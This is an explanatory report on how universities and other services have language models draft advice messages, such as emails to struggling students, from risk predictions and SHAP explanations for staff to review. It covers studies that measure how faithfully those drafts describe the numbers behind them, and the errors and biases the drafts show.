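# Human review of advice drafted by language models: what advisers do, and whether they filter or accept the text

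## What does it mean for a model to draft advice and a person to decide?

In human review of model-drafted advice, a language model writes a message to a particular person and a staff member reads it before it goes out. Universities use this arrangement to write to students who are falling behind, clinics to answer patients' messages, and public advice services to help caseworkers reply to clients. The staff member may send the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it. Institutions that do this commonly say that the person keeps the final judgement, but that phrase can refer to several different amounts of control.

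### From a flag to an email

Suppose a student in an online degree stops logging in to a course in the fourth week and misses a quiz. A predictive model compares the student's record with those of earlier students and estimates a 71% chance of failing. The university flags students above 60%, so the student's name appears on an adviser's screen. A language model then receives the 71% estimate, the login dates, the missed quiz and the name of the course, and drafts a three-paragraph message that mentions the absence, recommends the tutoring centre, gives the deadline for dropping the course and offers an appointment. The student may have written last week about a death in the family, in which case a cheerful reminder about tutoring is the wrong thing to send. The adviser reads the draft and can approve it, edit it, or discard it and call the student.

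The 71% and the accompanying facts are the *structured output*, the numbers or labels that a model or database supplies. The three paragraphs are the *draft*, text that a language model writes for someone to approve, edit or discard. The *adviser* is the staff member responsible for the advice, such as a tutor, teaching assistant, clinician or caseworker, and the *recipient* is the student, patient or client who gets it. An arrangement is *human-in-the-loop* if a person must act before the system's output takes effect, even if that act is a single click by an adviser who has not read the text.

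Arizona Online, the University of Arizona's online unit, works in much this way. According to the university, it began a pilot in early 2025 with software from the company Risely, which connects the course platform, the enrolment records and the system that logs contact with students. The fullest account is UPCEA's *Using AI to Expand Proactive Student Success Outreach* (2026), a case study from an association for online and continuing education. The software uses a risk model to identify students who may need attention and helps draft messages to them. Staff called success coaches review, edit and send every message. The team sent nearly 5,000 personalised emails in seven weeks (roughly 700 a week), compared with about 400 in a year (roughly eight a week) before the pilot.

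### Prediction and prose

The two models do different work. A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a label. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) lists the usual methods in student support as regularised logistic regression, gradient boosting and random forests. These methods learn from past records which patterns came before success or withdrawal.

Hubbard and Amponsah (2025), in *Feature Engineering on LMS Data to Optimize Student Performance Prediction*, built models from nine semesters of logins and grades at Stephen F. Austin State University in Texas. Using only logins from the first four weeks, their best model came within one grade point of a student's semester average 76% of the time. Coursework grades from the whole semester raised this to 90%, but by then it was too late to help the students. Predicting who would leave the university was harder.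 Four weeks of logins gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A flag of this kind is a rough prediction, and the adviser may be unable to check it, because no adviser or individual professor at that university can see all of a student's platform data.

A language model has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, and it can turn a table of numbers into a courteous paragraph. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) shows the two forms side by side. One panel lists how much each input pushed the prediction up or down (a kind of feature attribution), and these contributions sum to a predicted effect of 0.2150. The other panel is the paragraph that a small language model trains on, where 0.2150 becomes "slightly below the average effect". The paragraph ends by recommending that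 the student be enrolled in advanced mathematics, a recommendation that does not appear in the list of contributions.

The language model can also come first. In *CS-Guide*, Chacko, Haiduc and colleagues (2025) had a language model read the weekly journals of computer science students at Florida State University and mark whether each one mentioned, say, illness or homesickness. A separate rule table or classifier then chose the response, such as a referral to tutoring. So "the AI recommended it" is ambiguous. A message may be wrong because the prediction was wrong or because the text misstates a sound prediction. An adviser who compares the draft with the risk score will catch only the second kind of error.

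### How colleges got here

The best-known predecessor is Course Signals at Purdue University in Indiana, which began as a research project in 2005, according to Campus Technology's *Purdue University* (2011). Purdue University's *Signals tells students how they're doing even before the test* (2009) describes its launch to more than 11,000 students in over 500 course sections. An algorithm checked more than 20 data points and turned them into a red, yellow or green light on the course page. Instructors then sent messages suggesting help sessions or extra reading.

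Signals, Purdue's early-warning system, already had a person in the loop. Its algorithm alerted the instructor, who then decided whether to show the student a light, as John Fritz of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County pointed out in a comment on e-Literate's blog post *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems*. Fritz was drawing on the work of Purdue researcher Kimberly Arnold, who had found that instructors varied a good deal in whether, when and how they did this. Critics later disputed Purdue's evidence that Signals kept students enrolled, but Times Higher Education's *Student retention software comes under microscope* noted that they did not attack the early-warning approach itself. Commercial products copied the analytics, and many gave the risk information to instructors and left them to decide what to do next.

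When a dashboard shows a risk score, someone still has to write the message to the student. *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R* (2026) makes the general point that advisers need output they can act on, not risk scores alone. For years colleges used fixed text for this. An email in *Starfish Automated Emails Faculty to Students* (UCCS, 2020), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, has a slot for the instructor's address above a standard list of tutoring centres. Chatbots of the period also relied on fixed text. In *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, Mata, Russell and Page (2026) studied one at California State University, Northridge, that matched students' questions to prepared answers and passed the rest to staff. Their randomised trial followed about 8,700 students for four years. Students with the chatbot completed more of their time-sensitive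 administrative tasks, but the researchers detected no effect on grades or on staying enrolled.

Staff can check a template or a prepared answer once, and the system can then send it many times. A language model drafts a new message each time, so each one needs to be read separately. Drafting with language models was still uncommon in advising offices in 2025. Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), which summarises a survey across more than 825 US institutions, found that 3% of frontline staff used the AI features in their advising software.

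### Too many students per adviser

The main reason for wanting drafts is the size of advisers' caseloads. In *Caseload Alignment for Holistic Advising and Student Success*, Newkirk-Kotfila (2026) collects national caseload figures for the United States and notes that the profession has no agreed standard. EdNC's *The state of advising at NC community colleges* adds a late-2025 survey of 22 North Carolina colleges.

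| Setting | Students per adviser | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for research universities | 250 | Newkirk-Kotfila |
| Public four-year institutions, average | 286 | Newkirk-Kotfila |
| Public two-year institutions, average | 319 | Newkirk-Kotfila |
| North Carolina colleges, average | 258 | EdNC |
| North Carolina colleges where only professional staff advise | 338 | EdNC |
| Forsyth Technical Community College, professional staff | 450 | EdNC |
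| Arizona Online, success coaches | about 1,200 | UPCEA |

The averages probably understate full-time advisers' caseloads, because they include lecturers who advise only a few dozen students each. North Carolina's state director of advising told EdNC that caseloads at most of the state's colleges are between 400 and 1,000 students, and that in the busy season an adviser with 500 students sees each for 15 to 20 minutes. Tyton Partners found that staffing shortages are pushing more than 70% of large and public institutions to raise caseloads further.

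Writing to students individually does not fit into such a schedule. If looking up a record and writing a personal message takes ten minutes, which is a plausible assumption, then one message to each of 300 students takes 50 hours. For an Arizona Online coach with 1,200 students, it takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. Much of that time is spent looking things up. Before the pilot, the coaches often had to gather information by hand from three disconnected systems. The saving that UPCEA describes therefore comes from connecting the data as well as from drafting the messages, and the case study does not separate the two.

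### Why keep a person in between

Letting the software send the messages would address the university's limited capacity, but one objection is that language models make false statements in fluent prose. *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2026), a study of a drafting tool for advisers, points out that general-purpose models lack authoritative knowledge of an institution's rules and are prone to invent answers, and that a wrong answer can delay a student's graduation.

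Even an accurate draft may suit the student badly, because the student's record contains limited information. The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble, Who Is Responsible* observes that a sudden drop in attendance looks the same in the data whether the cause is flu, a mental health crisis or fear of a parent's arrest. An adviser may know the cause or know to ask about it.

Human approval also affects who is accountable for the advice. US law requires most college employees to report certain disclosures, such as sexual assault, to designated officials. It is unclear whether a chatbot that receives such a disclosure, or its manufacturer, has any duty to report it. Georgia State University in Atlanta avoids a related difficulty by forwarding any message that mentions mental health to a member of staff in the Dean of Students Office. A named adviser who approves each message gives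 the student someone to complain to and the university someone to hold to account. This is useful even if the adviser changes nothing, but it is a different benefit from catching errors.

### What the adviser decides

"Final judgement" can mean deciding whether to contact the student, what to recommend, or how to word it. An adviser can make one of these decisions and leave the others to the model.

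Georgia State's system raises more than 100,000 alerts a year. Each goes first to the student's own adviser, who decides whether to respond with a phone call, a meeting, a text or a routine email. Staff write and vet every answer the university's chatbot can give, but the software picks which one to send, and staff take no part in the individual exchange. Some newer commercial tools make the decision to contact a student themselves. The EDU Ledger reports that EAB markets an assistant that "launches the right next step autonomously", without waiting for an adviser to log in. However, an administrator at Louisiana State University praises the same product only for help with wording, saying it makes the team's emails more direct. *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025) describes a loop of "prediction-recognition-intervention" in which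 a language model writes reminder emails to likely dropouts, and none of the three named steps is a review by staff.

Formally, the Arizona Online coaches make all three decisions. But by the time a coach opens a draft, the risk model has proposed whom to write to and the language model has proposed what to tell them. A coach can edit the draft by making a stiff greeting warmer without changing the software's recommendation. Counting edits to greetings together with edits to recommendations will therefore overstate how much the adviser decided.

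Advisers also decide whom to contact, which is easy to overlook because the model drafts nothing for students it does not flag. An adviser who only reviews drafts can withhold messages but cannot initiate contact with those students. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising alongside a risk algorithm, found signs that advisers were using information outside the algorithm to support at-risk students it had failed to identify. Advisers sometimes decline to act on alerts, too. The University of South Carolina reports that its advisers handled 1,074 alerts in 2025–26 and attempted outreach for 985 of them. It cites mistaken and duplicate alerts as reasons for making no attempt.

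### Following too readily, or not at all

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. For example, an adviser with forty drafts to review before lunch might approve one that recommends a course the student has already passed. Good drafts may make this worse, because people who monitor a reliable system for a long time check it less carefully, as Jiang and colleagues note from earlier research on automation.

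The opposite failing is to reject sound advice because a machine produced it, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. An adviser with this habit rewrites accurate drafts from scratch or ignores well-founded flags, and the student waits longer for help that is no better.

The share of drafts that advisers edit does not show how well they review them. If the advisers in an office send 90% of drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent or the advisers may have stopped reading. Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. UPCEA reports how many emails were sent in the Arizona Online pilot, but not how many the coaches changed or stopped. If the coaches had approved every draft unchanged, students would have received the same text that a fully automatic system would have sent, only later. The evidence therefore has to show whether an adviser's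 approval changes what is sent.

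## How does a language model turn a prediction into written advice?

After a system calculates a risk score, a program often works out which inputs raised or lowered it. The result goes into a *prompt*, along with the score and the case data. The prompt is the set of instructions and data that a language model receives and uses to write the draft. Some systems also check the draft automatically before the adviser sees it.

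### The case data and the prediction

Lena is an invented student in the sixth week of an introductory statistics course. She has missed three of five quizzes, handed in two of three assignments late and logged in about one day a week. Her earlier grades average B+. A predictive model gives her a 0.42 probability of passing. The average prediction for students on the course is 0.70, and the university flags anyone below 0.50.

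Real systems use more inputs than this. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) computed 45 measures of behaviour from students' clicks on videos and quizzes in the first five weeks of three online courses. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, which suits a predictive model, but means that a count of study sessions might become 0.09. Someone has to convert such values back before a student can understand them.

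### Dividing up the prediction

The 0.42 gives an adviser little to write about. Feature attribution supplies the missing detail, input by input. The commonest method is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It divides up the gap between one person's prediction and the average prediction:

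prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions

The prediction for student x is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where φ₀ is the average prediction and φ₁ to φ_M are the contributions of the M inputs.

| Input | Lena's record | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | 0.70 |
| Missed quizzes | 3 of 5 | −0.15 |
| Late work | 2 of 3 assignments | −0.09 |
| Few logins | 1 day a week | −0.08 |
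| Earlier grades | B+ average | +0.04 |
| **Prediction for Lena** | | **0.42** |

SHAP finds these contributions by adding the student's inputs one at a time and recording how the expected prediction changes. Suppose the model used only quizzes and logins. With nothing known about Lena, the expected prediction is 0.70. With only her quizzes known it is 0.52, with only her logins 0.59, and with both 0.47. If the quizzes come first, they account for a drop of 0.18 and the logins for a further 0.05. If the logins come first, they account for 0.11 and the quizzes for 0.12. The order matters because a student who seldom logs in will probably miss quizzes too, so the two inputs carry some of the same information. SHAP averages over both orders, which gives −0.15 for the quizzes and −0.08 for the logins. With four inputs there are 24 orders to average over, and with dozens of inputs the software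 has to estimate the result.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions meets all three of these conditions. The contributions must add up exactly to the prediction. An absent input must contribute zero. If the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution must not fall.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to calculate a prediction while some inputs are still unknown, so it does not give each student a single correct explanation. If Lena's logins are unknown, the software could average over the logins of all students, or only over those of students who missed as many quizzes as she did. The two choices can give different contributions, though both sets will add up to 0.42. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*,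 compared five explanation methods and found that they disagreed systematically about the same students and the same models. A statement such as "Missed quizzes are the main reason" therefore depends partly on the method used.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of explaining the scores that models gave to the quality of teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts. SHAP and language models were each used to identify the sentences important to a score. Deleting the sentences identified with SHAP typically changed the score more, and more coherently, than deleting those identified by the language models. The study used transcripts rather than student records, but its result favours computing the explanation separately and giving it to the language model as data, instead of asking the language model to explain the score.

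Even a correctly computed contribution describes only how the predictive model reached its prediction. The −0.15 means that the missed quizzes lowered Lena's predicted chance of passing by 15 percentage points. It does not mean that sitting them would raise her actual chance by that much. She may have missed them because she was ill, and the illness may be what threatens her grade.

### The prompt and the draft

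The simplest way to pass on an explanation is as a list. López-Pernas, Song and colleagues, in *LLMs for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a tutorial for education researchers, give a language model the name, value and SHAP contribution of each input for one student and ask for a clear narrative for a teacher. A prompt for a message to Lena needs more than that:

> Write to Lena, a student in introductory statistics, in her adviser's name. Use only the facts below.
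>
> Average predicted chance of passing: 0.70. Lena: 0.42. Missed quizzes: 3 of 5 (−0.15). Late assignments: 2 of 3 (−0.09). Logins: 1 day a week (−0.08). Earlier grades: B+ average (+0.04).
>
> Recommendation: the quiz review session on Thursday at 4 p.m., and a 20-minute appointment with the adviser.
>
> Do not mention the prediction. Do not guess why she has been absent. Use at most 90 words.

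A language model might return this:

> Dear Lena,
>
> You have missed three of the five statistics quizzes so far, and two of your assignments came in late. Your earlier grades are good, and there is still time to catch up. I recommend the quiz review session on Thursday at 4 p.m. Please also book a 20-minute appointment with me so we can plan the next few weeks.

Nearly all of this comes from the prompt, but the language model added "there is still time to catch up" because messages of this kind often contain it. Whether that is true depends on the course's rules about missed quizzes. The draft also leaves out the logins, a small choice about which information matters.

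Language models often add unsupported claims when they explain numbers. In the tutorial by López-Pernas and colleagues, one student's regular reading of the forum had a contribution of −0.02, which is close to zero. The language model's text explained this by claiming that passive reading helps grades less than active participation. In another test, the researchers supplied only the importance of each input, not whether it raised or lowered grades. The text still described some inputs as raising grades, which the researchers pointed out importance scores cannot show. They used a very small model, and larger ones make fewer such mistakes, but the prompt encouraged this one by requesting information the data didn't contain.

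### What would have to change

SHAP explains why Lena's prediction is 0.42. A counterfactual describes a small change to her inputs that would have produced a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses three uses for counterfactuals: understanding a decision, contesting it, and, most relevant to advice, altering future decisions.

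A program finds counterfactuals by trial. It changes one input, runs the predictive model again, and moves on to combinations if no single change is enough. For Lena, the results might look like this:

| Change to Lena's record | New prediction | Above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 missed quizzes instead of 3 | 0.48 | No |
| 1 missed quiz instead of 3 | 0.53 | Yes |
| No late work, and logins on 3 days a week | 0.54 | Yes |

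The program has to run the model again with the changed record to get these figures, because they cannot be worked out from the SHAP table. Adding 0.15 back to 0.42 gives 0.57, but 0.57 does not correspond to any particular number of quizzes.

Counterfactuals are easier to turn into advice than attributions because they contain an action, an amount and a target. "Missed quizzes: −0.15" leaves the writer to work out what Lena should do, and "earlier grades: +0.04" concerns something she can no longer change. A counterfactual search can exclude earlier grades and offer two or three options. Lena cannot go back and take the quizzes she missed, so the writer still has to translate "one missed quiz instead of three" into "take the remaining quizzes". Only a new prediction with later data will show whether that moves her above the line.

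The search for counterfactuals also needs limits on which inputs it can change. In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes and Vitrià (2024) used a public dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and let every input vary. For a married man of 41 in a blue-collar job, the program produced five counterfactuals. One made him divorced and gave him a professional job, and another made him a self-employed woman. GPT-4o, which summarised them, then listed being divorced as a route to higher income and wrongly added that this held "even with the same" education and occupation, when that counterfactual had also changed his occupation.

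As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o write a short program that counted how many counterfactuals supported each reason. It found three for education and one for divorce. The count was right, but it could not show that GPT-4o had misdescribed the case. The final text still mentioned divorce, but added that changing one's marital status was not a practical recommendation. An adviser would have cut the passage at once, but a less absurd error of the same kind, such as crediting logins for an improvement that came from quizzes, would be much harder to notice.

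A counterfactual does not establish cause either. The model has learned that students who miss fewer quizzes pass more often, but missing fewer quizzes may not improve Lena's chance of passing.

### From ChatGPT to chained prompts

Teo Susnjak of Massey University in New Zealand was among the first to combine prediction, explanation and a language model in one system for student advice. In their tutorial, López-Pernas and colleagues explain that a predictive model estimates a student's chance of success and SHAP identifies the behaviour behind the estimate. Counterfactuals then supply the smallest changes that would lead to a more favourable prediction, and a language model puts those changes into words. Susnjak's demonstration used ChatGPT, and one message told a student with an average of 53% to engage more with online materials and quizzes. The framework had not been formally evaluated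 when the tutorial appeared. Massey's support team later used Susnjak's daily risk scores in deciding whom to contact, according to *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, but that study evaluated the support students received, not the wording of generated messages.

iLLuMinaTE, which researchers at the Swiss university EPFL led, gives the language model more to do. It uses two prompts in a row. The first contains the prediction, the explanation scores, the student's data, the course outline and instructions based on a theory of how people explain things. There are eight sets of instructions. One, on abnormal conditions, asks for causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control. The language model writes a report, and the second prompt asks it to shorten the report to at most 200 words in the tone of a comforting professor. The message must cover the student's goal, progress and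 next steps, without revealing the prediction.

Swamy and colleagues generated 21,915 explanations with three language models and three explanation methods, then asked 114 university students to read a selection as if the texts concerned their own courses. The students preferred iLLuMinaTE's explanations to the standard output of the explanation methods 89.52% of the time, but picking at random would have favoured iLLuMinaTE 75% of the time, because each choice offered three iLLuMinaTE texts and one standard one. The study also reports performance gains of 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method. The researchers simulated these gains by raising the relevant numbers in student records and running a predictive model again, so no student's actual grade changed.

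In the paper's sample drafts, three language models used the same data to write about a student whom the predictive model expected to pass. The student's number of study sessions in week five was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o described the student's engagement that week as "notably low", while Llama 3 praised the student's "high engagement". Llama 3 was wrong, since the value is near the bottom of the scale. But GPT-4o also had little basis for calling the value abnormal, because the paper's example prompt includes no class average. These models date from 2024. Current ones would probably read the number correctly, but they would still lack the class average.

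### Checking a draft by program

A program can easily find some mistakes. In Lena's case, it could confirm that "three of the five" and "Thursday at 4 p.m." match the prompt, and that the message contains no probability and presents her earlier grades as a strength.

The most thorough version of this is in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, an August 2026 study by Pan, Meng and Suk at Teachers College, Columbia University. Their predictive model estimates how much taking advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college. A ledger then breaks the estimate down into an average, a contribution for each important input and a remainder. The researchers did not use SHAP because its contributions must add up exactly, which leaves no unexplained remainder to report.

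A large language model turned each ledger into a paragraph. It could interpret a contribution only with phrases from a prepared list, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". Validators, which are programs that test the text against fixed rules, then checked three things:

- The average, the contributions and the remainder add up to the estimate.
- Every input that the ledger cites appears in the paragraph with its value and its contribution.
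- Every number in the paragraph comes from the ledger.

Paragraphs that failed went back for repair. The researchers used about 7,300 accepted paragraphs, which cost less than $4 to generate, to train a small model that runs on a laptop, so student records need not leave the machine. Once trained, the small model receives a student's characteristics and produces the estimate, the ledger, the paragraph and the recommendation on its own.

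For 1,834 students whose records it had not seen in training, 98.8% of its paragraphs passed the full audit. But at this stage the audit compares each paragraph with the ledger that the small model has just written, and that ledger can be wrong. The researchers print one such case:

| | Original model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of advanced mathematics | +0.2150 | +0.3292 |
| Joint contribution of mathematics score and school climate | −0.0156 | +0.0731 |
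| Does the ledger add up? | Yes | Yes |

The small model turned a slight disadvantage into the student's largest advantage, although its arithmetic was perfect. It also recommended advanced mathematics to all 1,834 students, including 34 for whom the original model had advised against it. An adviser could not detect either problem by comparing the paragraph with the ledger beside it, and would also need to see the original model's output.

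### Wording a recommendation or inventing one

Lena's prompt already contained the recommendation. The university had decided that students who miss quizzes should hear about the review session, and the language model only had to phrase it. Similarly, in CS-Guide, the Florida State system, a rule table or classifier chooses the response instead of the language model. The training texts in the Teachers College study also follow a fixed rule, recommending the course if the estimated effect is above zero.

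iLLuMinaTE leaves the choice to the language model. The second prompt asks for two recommended actions tied to particular weeks of the course, and nothing in the explanation scores determines what they should be. In the sample draft by Gemma 2, the third language model, the student should review the Fourier transform and think about how audio and video compression work. The scores behind this draft concerned study sessions and video clicks. The advice is sensible enough, but it came from the course outline and the language model's general knowledge, and no one had calculated that it would help this student.

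Suppose the line with Lena's recommendation were replaced by "Recommend two steps that Lena should take". The draft might advise her to drop statistics by Friday and retake it in the summer. Her adviser would have to check whether Friday is the deadline, whether the summer course exists, whether dropping statistics would affect her financial aid, and whether a later course requires it. None of this is in the SHAP table, and a validator that compares the draft with the table would find nothing wrong. Drafting from retrieved policy documents can help with the deadline, but not with whether Lena should drop the course.

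A fixed recommendation can also be wrong for Lena, for instance if she works on Thursday afternoons. But a department can vet a list of twenty recommendations once, so the adviser only has to judge whether the one in the draft suits the student. If the language model generates the recommendation, the adviser must also check in every draft that the advice is possible, permitted and accurate.

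## What can be wrong with a drafted recommendation?

Suppose Lena's adviser opens this draft instead of the earlier one:

> Dear Lena,
>
> I am writing mainly because of your late assignments. You have also missed two of the five quizzes and log in only about one day a week, and your earlier grades suggest that you find courses like this one difficult. You can drop statistics until Friday without affecting your financial aid. If you stay, please log in at least three times a week and come to the review session on Thursday at 4 p.m.

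The message reads as smoothly as the first one, but six of its statements are wrong or doubtful. The adviser needs different information to notice them:

| In the draft | Problem | What the adviser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Late work is the main reason | Wrong order: missed quizzes lowered the prediction more | SHAP table |
| Two missed quizzes | Wrong value: she missed three | Student record |
| Earlier grades are a bad sign | Wrong direction: they raised the prediction | SHAP table |
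| Dropping the course won't affect financial aid | She would fall below the credit minimum for her aid | Financial aid rules |
| Come on Thursday at 4 p.m. | She works on Thursday afternoons | Knowledge of Lena |
| Log in three times a week | It may not improve her grade | Evidence about what helps students |

An adviser who compares the draft with the structured output can find the first three errors, but not the others or an error in the prediction itself. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* also includes simulations in which the true effect for every student was known. The small model closely reproduced the true effects when it learned from them. When it learned from realistic estimates instead, almost all the remaining error came from the estimates, and the paragraphs were just as good when the estimates were poor.

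### Comparing the text with the numbers

A draft is faithful if its account of a prediction agrees with the structured output. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated the comparison. A second language model reads the text without seeing the SHAP table. For each factor it lists the rank (how important the text makes it sound), the sign (whether it raises or lowers the prediction) and the value, if the text gives one. An ordinary program then compares this list with the table and calculates three scores:

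accuracy = items that match the table ÷ items found in the text

For the draft above, the comparison looks like this:

| Factor | Rank in draft / table | Sign in draft / table | Value in draft / record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late work | 1 / 2 | lowers / lowers | none given |
| Missed quizzes | 2 / 1 | lowers / lowers | 2 / 3 |
| Few logins | 3 / 3 | lowers / lowers | 1 day / 1 day |
| Earlier grades | 4 / 4 | lowers / raises | none given |
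| **Accuracy** | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **1 of 2** |

A draft that swaps late work and quizzes loses two points for rank for a single mistake, so rank accuracy can make a text look worse than it is. Value accuracy can make a text look better than it is, because a draft that avoids numbers has no wrong values to count.

To test the checker, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values before a language model wrote from them. The checker flagged all 60 of the resulting faulty texts. It also flagged eight of 60 explanations that the researchers wrote by hand. One of the eight was a false alarm, but the other seven contained a real error or wording too vague to settle a factor's rank or sign, so people evidently make these mistakes too. The shuffled texts were a fairly easy test, though, since shuffling usually creates several errors at once. The researchers also assumed that the 52 handwritten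 explanations the checker didn't flag were correct.

### Good records described as problems

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens used this kind of checker in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), a study of credit, employment, school and law school data. They sampled 400 people for whom a prediction led to an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan or compulsory remedial classes. Five language models explained each decision using the three factors with the largest SHAP contributions. The researchers checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

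| Model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, school data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 88.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 71.0% |

All five models copied most values correctly, but the two small models, at the bottom of the table, got the sign right only 71–76% of the time. In 86% of all sign errors, the text presented a favourable factor as a reason for the unfavourable decision, as Lena's draft does with her earlier grades. The small models made this error with more than half of the favourable factors they described, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

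One cause of errors is that the prompt may contain nothing that explains the decision. In the school data, the threshold for remedial classes was a 10% predicted chance of failing, so some students with good records met it. For a third of the sampled students, all three main factors favoured passing. In these cases, two of the models described strengths as risks, for example by mentioning past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class.

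The other cause is that a model's general knowledge can override the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed every sign in their SHAP tables and found that four language models still wrote the original, more intuitive sign 15% to 31% of the time, compared with about 4% expected from their ordinary error rate. In the student data, this happened most often with past class failures. These errors are hard to spot by reading because the false version sounds more sensible than the true one.

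A model can misstate the factors behind a decision even when its prompt is strict. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a very small model only the four main factors behind a credit decision and told it how to use them. In the case they audited, the text reversed three of the four factors. This is a single case, but it supports their recommendation to check the text after the model has written it.

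These errors also affect some groups more than others. In the school data, students in poor health were more likely to have three favourable main factors (44%, compared with 25% of students in good health), so the model was more likely to invent problems for them. Hiding their health from the model did not help, because the other data triggered the errors.

Revealing it caused a different problem. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its texts about students in poor health and 2% of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, and when girls were relabelled as boys, its texts about them became only as positive as those about boys. An adviser reading one message at a time could not detect that difference.

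Only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when health, sex and similar attributes were withheld. Stronger models were available by late 2026, but a university that runs a small model on its own computers to protect student records may still get results like those of the less accurate models.

### Sending the draft back for revision

If a checker can find an error, the system can ask for a correction before the adviser sees the draft. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested such loops on 100 explanations, using the worst of four batches so that there was plenty to repair. The checker found errors in 30 of them. In the best arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received feedback stating only which factor was wrong and whether the problem was its rank, sign or value. One revision reduced the number of faulty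 texts to six, and a second to three. DeepSeek's model left 14 faulty texts with the brief feedback and five when the feedback also gave the correction.

Some problems remained after revision. The checker misread vague wording, such as a "slight" effect followed by a "minor" one, and kept reporting errors in texts that were arguably correct. Drafts again misdescribed counterintuitive factors. For one student, having no family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the first draft described it as a disadvantage. Revision corrected most such errors, but not all.

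He and Martens also added a critic that suggested ways to make the text flow better. With this critic, 28 of the 100 texts were still faulty after two revisions. Some of its suggestions grouped similar factors, which put them in the wrong order of importance, and others changed a factor's sign to fit common sense.

The same kind of checker guided the revisions and measured the results, so any error it missed counted as a success. Its earlier perfect score on shuffled texts is somewhat reassuring. In Lena's draft, a loop like this would probably correct the first three errors and leave the other three.

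### Mistakes about the rules

*SmartCourse* (2025), a study of a course-advising system for undergraduates, found that even with the student's transcript and degree plan, the language model occasionally suggested courses that were not on the official list or not relevant to the student's major. A reviewer needs the course catalogue to notice these errors, which a SHAP table cannot reveal.

Software can check some rules directly. *Aurora* (2026) describes an advising system that combines a language model with explicit rules for matters such as prerequisites. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) instead describes an assistant for the University of South Carolina that must cite a policy document in every substantive answer and is meant to refuse to recommend courses. Its search ranked a relevant passage first for 98.9% of 90 test questions, but this does not measure whether the answers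 stated the rules correctly. In a separate test of 30 difficult requests, the assistant refused 86% of those it should have refused. An adviser still has to open the cited passage, but that is quicker than looking for it.

A draft can also mislead by omission. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) therefore counts incomplete answers separately from invented ones. If Lena's draft gave the correct deadline for dropping statistics without mentioning financial aid, every sentence in it would be true, but she could lose her aid by following it.

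### True reasons and advice that fails

Suppose the university refuses Lena a hardship grant because she has an unpaid fee and her income form is missing. The draft mentions only the unpaid fee. She pays it and applies again, and the university refuses her again because the form is still missing.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, November 2026) calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has this property if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. If several reasons each justify a refusal on their own, the explanation must cite at least one fact from each. Lena's reasons are the fee and the form, so an explanation that cites only the fee fails. If both reasons depended on the same fact, citing that fact would be enough.

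Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs, including those for US federal student aid, food assistance and public housing. Twenty language models then explained refusals, and the programs could calculate exactly whether each explanation offered a way to approval. In six of the seven systems, naming a single correct reason was almost never enough when several applied. The models' results for refusals with several reasons varied widely:

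| Models | Explanations with recourse validity |
|---|---|
| Open models, 8–21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| Open models, 27–32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| Frontier models | 92–99% |

Four of the open models improved from 40–77% to 89–99% when they were allowed to reason before answering. Refusals with four or more independent reasons remained difficult, and the frontier models averaged 84% on them.

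Recourse validity counts an explanation as valid if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if the text never suggests that change. Arunkumar therefore also had a program apply the changes the explanations proposed. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The same explanations had recourse validity in 37% to 95% of cases.

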